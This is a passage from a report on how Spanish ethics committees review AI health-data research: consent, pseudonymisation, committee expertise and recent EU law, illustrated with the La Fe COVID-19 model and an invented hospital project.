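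The guidelines also propose a procedure for re-identification. Normally the team asks the committee first, explaining why it needs to re-identify people, how many, and who will see their identities, and attaching a report from the data protection officer. If someone's health is in immediate danger, the team can go ahead with the data protection officer's approval and inform the committee afterwards. A committee could ask for the protocol to include this procedure, so that a team that discovers a dangerous result doesn't have to invent one.

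A separate exception in the 17th additional provision lets health authorities and public institutions responsible for public health surveillance carry out studies without consent in situations of exceptional gravity. An ordinary hospital team could not rely on this exception merely because there was a pandemic. It would need to use the rule for pseudonymised data or another legal route.

### A COVID-19 study at La Fe

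Reina-Reina, Barrera and colleagues (2023), in *Developing an interpretable machine learning model for predicting COVID-19 patients deteriorating prior*, describe a project much like the invented one. They used 8,844 blood samples from 2,935 unvaccinated patients of La Fe hospital in Valencia to predict who would need intensive care or die. Their model flagged about 78% of the samples from severe patients, but more than half of the samples it flagged were false positives. The model still needed testing on data from other hospitals.

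La Fe's ethics committee approved the study. According to the ethics statement, the researchers did not need consent because the processing was "anonymised or pseudonymised" under Article 16.3 of Law 41/2002 and the 17th additional provision. In the data availability section, they offer "pseudo-anonymised" data to other researchers for non-commercial purposes if the recipients comply with data protection law.

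Article 16.3 makes anonymity the general rule and then exempts research that follows the 17th additional provision, so authors who cite both may have written "or" simply to name both options. The offer of data suggests pseudonymisation, but "pseudo-anonymised" is not a legal category. A short statement in a journal doesn't show what the committee saw, and the protocol may have been precise. Nothing in the wording suggests that anyone acted improperly.

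A committee that finds the same "or" in a protocol should ask whether anyone will keep a key. If so, the data are pseudonymised for the hospital and the safeguards apply. If the hospital plans to destroy the key, the committee should ask whether someone could still recognise patients from their ages, dates and test results. It should also ask what happens if the study finds something a patient needs to know.

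The study also shows how a strict consent rule could weaken a model. Of its 534 severe patients, 392 died, and the researchers could not have asked them for consent afterwards. Yet these patients made up 73% of the severe cases the model had to learn from. A model trained only on survivors who consented could miss the patients who most need help. The GDPR does not cover the dead, but the same problem arises with survivors who are too ill to answer or whom the hospital cannot reach.

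### What patients can still agree to

Consent has weaknesses besides false promises of anonymity. The Catalan authority, citing an EDPB opinion on clinical trials, notes that people who are ill, poor or dependent on an institution may not be free to refuse, so their consent may not be a valid legal basis for using their data. De Lecuona is right that a signature is not enough, but consent is not obsolete. The 2,000 app users in the invented project can make a real choice if refusing does not affect their care.

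People can also consent to research that nobody has planned in detail. In its April 2026 draft guidelines on scientific research, the European Data Protection Board (EDPB, 2026) accepts "broad consent" to an area of research if the researchers follow ethical standards and add safeguards to compensate for the vague purpose. Under "dynamic consent", people decide about each project once its purpose is known. Researchers can combine the two. The news site apd.cat reports that an ethics committee or another independent body must supervise the use of broad consent (*Europe sets after six years how to reuse health data in research*, 2026). The consultation on the draft ran until 25 June 2026.

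These guidelines support de Lecuona's demand for safeguards and oversight but conflict with her description of consent as obsolete. Dynamic consent gives people more control, but the hospital must stay in touch with them for years, and those who stop answering may differ medically from those who continue. For a low-risk study, broad consent with an easy way to withdraw is often the better choice.

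Spanish law already allows a form of broad consent. Under the 17th additional provision, people can agree to research in general areas linked to a medical or research specialty. Nicolás Jiménez and colleagues cite blood diseases and genomic studies as examples, and consider consent to "any biomedical research" too broad. Yet they accept that a hospital may collect data for biomedical research in general if it relies on the research exception instead of consent. The law may therefore allow broader research without consent than a patient can authorise by signing a form, so the committee's review matters most when nobody has asked the patient.

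If new data are collected with consent for one study, the hospital can reuse them in a related area without asking for consent again. It must publish the required information about the new use and obtain a favourable report from the committee.

The hospital could replace its promise of anonymity to the app users with one it can keep: "We will replace your name with a code. A department outside the research team will keep the list that links codes to names. The researchers may not try to find out who you are. We cannot rule out that someone will one day recognise you from your data. If we discover a serious danger to your health, we may use the list to contact you."

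## What committees would have to change, and what has been taken up

To judge whether the hospital can keep the promise in that leaflet, someone on the committee has to understand how the hospital will separate codes from names. According to de Lecuona, committees lack the members and skills to answer such questions. She asks for reforms as small as inviting a data scientist to meetings and as large as building public European data systems, so a single committee can act on only a few of them.

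### Experts on the committee

De Lecuona wants committees to bring in experts in AI, data science, health apps and wearable devices, and especially in pseudonymisation. These experts can be permanent members or outside advisers. Every technology in a project should have its own expert, who takes part in the discussion before the committee decides.

This would protect patients from bad projects and could also get good ones approved sooner. Aliukonis, Gefenas and Lukaševičienė (2024), in *Proposals for adaptation of ethics review processes*, warn that a committee without technical knowledge may become over-cautious and delay research. Their report comes from irecs, an EU-funded project to improve the expertise of ethics reviewers. A committee can also approve a flawed project because nobody noticed the problem.

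The rule is too demanding if taken literally. The invented project involves a prediction model, an app, cloud storage and pseudonymisation, so it could need four experts. The committee at La Paz, a university hospital in Madrid, has 26 members, and its doctors do the work in their free time for modest allowances, according to its lay member, José Evaristo Moliné Jorques, in the congress book of ANCEI (2024), Spain's national association of research ethics committees. A small hospital has far fewer people it could ask to review such a project.

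Outside advisers are the cheaper option. Several hospitals could share a list of experts and pay them per project, and a committee would consult them only when none of its members can answer a question. Some studies, such as one that counts complications by age group, do not need a data scientist at the meeting.

### Monitoring and independence

Most European committees review AI projects before they start, but Aliukonis and colleagues found that monitoring after approval is less common. Projects can change after they are approved. The company in the example could add a function to its app six months later, or the hospital could retrain the model on new patients' data. De Lecuona therefore asks research centres for enough money and staff to follow projects from start to finish, including the publication of results and the handling of the data.

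Suppose a committee approves 100 projects a year and each lasts three years, so 300 are running at any time. Spending one hour a year on each would take 300 hours, or about eight weeks of full-time work. Volunteers cannot add that to their other duties, so de Lecuona is right that the centre has to pay for it.

A committee need not monitor every project closely. A part-time secretary could collect short annual reports, and the committee could look closely only at projects that have changed their data, recipients or model. Aliukonis and colleagues also recommend matching the type of review to the risk. Time spent monitoring a harmless study delays review of the next one, which may be more useful to patients.

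De Lecuona also wants centres to have rules for declaring conflicts of interest, including those arising from kinship, friendship or hierarchy. Hierarchy is a particular problem in a small hospital, where the lead researcher may be a committee member's boss. The member can leave the room, but if this happens often, the hospital should send such projects to another committee.

The data protection officer needs the same independence. De Lecuona writes that some institutions have appointed officers without respecting it, though she gives no examples. The law allows the officer to be an employee or an outside contractor, but an officer who also runs the hospital's IT department would have to assess their own decisions. A committee can ask about the officer's other duties at no cost.

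### New committees and new rules

Projects from hospital innovation departments compete with ordinary research for a committee's time, so de Lecuona wants separate ethics committees for innovation. They could be fairly centralised, or the authorities could give the job to a few existing committees. Each innovation committee would share a member with the research committee so the two can exchange information.

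Aliukonis and colleagues similarly propose that medical committees either include AI experts or leave AI projects to dedicated "digital ethics committees". They warn that dividing a review among several bodies could complicate it and lead to inconsistent decisions.

The invented project would run into this difficulty because it begins as research on old records and becomes innovation when the hospital starts using the model or the company starts selling it. If two committees have to approve it, patients may wait longer for a useful tool, and each committee may assume that the other has read the contract. A regional committee that handled such projects from beginning to end would avoid both problems and give small hospitals access to experts they could not find themselves.

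De Lecuona also noted in 2020 that the legislator had still not issued detailed rules on the powers, duties, accreditation and composition of committees, which had been pending since the Biomedical Research Law of 2007. Drug research has such rules. For example, Royal Decree 1090/2015 requires a committee to have at least ten members, including a layperson who represents the interests of patients.

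A committee that consulted only the 2007 law could also reject a lawful study of pseudonymised genetic data. Article 50.2 of that law allows research on genetic data only with express consent or after anonymisation. Nicolás Jiménez and colleagues explain that committees must read this article together with the data protection statute of 2018, which is more recent and has its own rules for research, including the 17th additional provision.

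### Do committees really lack expertise?

The guidelines contain no data on this, but other researchers had already reached a similar conclusion. Ienca, Ferretti and colleagues (2018), in *Considerations for ethics review of big data health research*, searched five databases, found 1,093 publications and analysed 263 of them, all from before September 2017. Only 13% of these made recommendations for ethics committees, and just five publications based their recommendations on empirical research. Authors disagreed about whether reviews should be simpler or stricter. Ienca and colleagues concluded that committees needed more technical training and should consider adding data scientists, security experts and bioinformaticians.

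Ienca and colleagues' review covers what academics wrote before the GDPR applied. It includes little about what committee members thought, and the team called for research on that.

The irecs project surveyed reviewers between February and April 2024. Aliukonis and colleagues received 242 responses, of which 149 were complete. They report detailed results for the European respondents, 58% of whom sat on a research ethics committee. When asked what hinders the ethics assessment of AI in health, 59% chose a lack of scientific or technical understanding, 46% a lack of guidelines, 44% a lack of ethics expertise and 41% a lack of training (respondents could choose more than one). About 80% wanted training in AI.

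These answers support de Lecuona's views on expertise but not clearly those on funding, since respondents chose lack of funding least often for every technology. Aliukonis and colleagues caution that respondents may not have counted a shortage of staff as a lack of funding. They also acknowledge that people interested in new technologies were probably more likely to respond. The results are for Europe as a whole, so Spanish committees may differ.

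It is less clear how satisfied the respondents were, because Aliukonis and colleagues give conflicting figures. They report in one chapter that 41% considered the current oversight of AI sufficient and 25% insufficient, but in another that 41% considered it insufficient. The first version is probably correct, because it includes both figures and compares them with those for other technologies.

### What the eight checks leave out

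The survey also suggests a weakness in the guidelines, though it relies on respondents' own estimates of their competence. The eight checks seem to help most with the subjects reviewers already know best. Among the European respondents, 72% felt competent to assess consent in AI research, and 58 to 64% felt competent on data protection, privacy and data sharing. Only 51 to 53% felt competent on bias, fairness, transparency and responsibility for the consequences of AI, and 21% felt incompetent on bias. The literature had a similar imbalance. Ienca and colleagues counted 146 mentions of privacy and confidentiality but only 34 of fairness and justice.

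Although de Lecuona mentions bias and holds that research must be scientifically sound, the eight checks concern data. None of them requires evidence that a model is accurate, works equally well for different patients or improves their care, so a project could pass them all with a model that harms people.

Suppose that 500 of 10,000 new patients develop complications. The invented model flags 400 of the 500, so the hospital reports that it detects 80% of cases. It also flags 950 of the 9,500 patients without complications, so about 70% of its alarms are false. Suppose also that 100 of the 500 patients with complications are over 85, and that the model flags only 50 of these, compared with 350 of the other 400. The model then misses half of the oldest patients with complications, which the overall figure of 80% does not show.

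The model may still be worth using if doctors currently recognise only 250 of the 500 patients in time. The committee should therefore ask how the model compares with current practice, how well it works for different groups, and whether the hospital has tested it on patients from another hospital or a later year. It should also ask what happens to patients after a false alarm.

*Artificial intelligence-related health research*, which the World Health Organization (WHO) published on 21 July 2026, has a wider scope. It covers research that analyses health data with AI, research that uses AI to carry out parts of a study, and research on AI tools intended for patients. WHO points out that even a study of anonymised public data can raise concerns about bias or hallucinations (false statements that an AI system presents as fact). A committee that followed only the eight checks would have little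 to ask about such a study.

WHO agrees with de Lecuona that committees may lack expertise, and adds that they examine research too early, before some risks have appeared. It also notes that private companies may not submit their research for review at all. But WHO is more cautious about giving committees extra work. AI allows researchers to carry out so many studies so quickly that a broader mandate could overwhelm committees, so funders, data access committees and health data hubs could take over some of the oversight. (WHO's diagnosis is not fully independent of the 2018 review, because Effy Vayena co-chaired the WHO expert group and was also one of Ienca's co-authors.)

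Aliukonis and colleagues discuss another way to reduce the load. Researchers and their institutions would be responsible for GDPR compliance, and the committee would only ask for a statement that somebody had assessed it, which would leave a small committee more time to examine the model. Spanish committees could not do this with pseudonymised health data, because the 17th additional provision gives them a role of their own. A statement is also easy to sign without much thought. As a compromise, the data protection officer could go through the eight checks before the meeting and send the committee a page on any unresolved issues. The members could then discuss the model and the company's aims.

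De Lecuona's one demand about how models work is that the legislator avoid "black box" AI, whose decisions people cannot understand. She argues that it widens the gap between what third parties know about people and what those people can control. An interpretable model helps doctors notice mistakes, but it is not necessarily accurate. La Fe's COVID-19 model was interpretable and still gave many false alarms. A strict ban on black boxes could also deprive patients of a model that is harder to explain but predicts better.

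The Comité Español de Ética de la Investigación, a national advisory body, offers a more practical rule in its *Recomendaciones éticas para la investigación en inteligencia artificial* (2023). It also wants AI systems to stop being black boxes, but it lets researchers declare and justify any difficulty in inspecting them. A reviewing committee could accept such a justification if the hospital has tested the model thoroughly.

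### What the law has changed since 2020

ANCEI held a workshop on reviewing AI projects at its congress in May 2024. One speaker, Guillermo Lazcoz Moratinos, a legal researcher and member of the Carlos III Health Institute's committee, advised committees to ask first what the AI is for. Some studies only use AI as a tool, but those that aim to develop an AI system for healthcare usually come under EU law on medical devices, which covers software intended for diagnosis, prediction, prognosis or treatment.

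The invented model would probably count as a medical device, so a company would need clinical evidence that it works before selling it. Device law therefore covers part of what the eight checks leave out. In Spain, Royal Decree 192/2023 also applies the ethical and methodological principles for drug trials to clinical investigations that test whether a device meets the legal requirements. De Lecuona asks for a general regulation of committees, which the decree does not provide.

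The EU AI Act, adopted in 2024, will not cover many projects at the time a committee reviews them. It exempts AI systems developed and used solely for scientific research. It also exempts research, testing and development before a system reaches the market or goes into service, except for testing in real-world conditions. Lazcoz suggests that committees treat the Act's requirements as good practice anyway. When he spoke, he expected the rules on health AI to take up to three years to apply, so a committee should check the current timetable before telling a hospital that they are binding.

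The Act partly meets the demand about black boxes. It requires high-risk systems to be transparent enough for users to interpret the results, but it does not ban models whose inner workings are hard to explain.

The European Health Data Space, an EU regulation adopted in 2025, comes closest to the data access and governance system de Lecuona wanted. At the ANCEI congress, the legal scholar Iñigo de Miguel Beriain explained that it requires holders of health databases to open them to research in the public interest. Public bodies will decide on applications for access, and most of these rules apply from March 2029. They should make health data easier to use, but they do not create a public European cloud, so hospitals may still depend on American companies for storage and computing.

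De Miguel Beriain also thinks the regulation may weaken one of the guidelines' premises, the traditional principle that the individual's interest comes before society's. He thinks the outcome will depend on the safeguards. The two interests may conflict less than they seem to, because the patients who benefit from better predictions are individuals too.

Neither of the two EU laws creates ethics committees for innovation or gives committees money for experts and monitoring. Those reforms are still up to the Spanish authorities and the hospitals.

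### Who has adopted the guidelines?

A limited web search by title found no Spanish ethics committee that has formally adopted the guidelines, and no committee page, form or guide that cites them. Some committees may use them without saying so online, but there is no evidence so far that the guidelines have changed how Spanish committees work.

The closest link is Fernando García López, who belonged to the Opinion Group and chaired the Carlos III Health Institute's committee when the guidelines came out. He then co-wrote the guide by Nicolás Jiménez and colleagues, which the committee approved six months later, on 27 May 2021. He may have brought ideas from the guidelines into the guide, but he had three co-authors, and the two documents would overlap anyway because they explain the same laws.

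The Catalan health department's guide is older than the guidelines, so any influence probably went from the guide to the guidelines. Two members of the Opinion Group worked in the data protection office that helped to publish the guide. Crue lists the Observatory's impact assessment method, which shows that the method has reached Spanish universities, but not that they use the guidelines.

The University of Barcelona's bioethics committee also asks for data management plans, but its practice may have shaped de Lecuona's advice, since she was a member in 2020 and refers readers to its forms.

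The recommendations of Spain's national research ethics committee, the Comité Español de Ética de la Investigación, resemble de Lecuona's guidelines but do not include them among their six references. Both warn about the limits of anonymisation. The committee states that it follows the approach of a Norwegian research ethics committee. It also cites the ethics guidelines of the EU's expert group on AI, which de Lecuona had cited in 2020.
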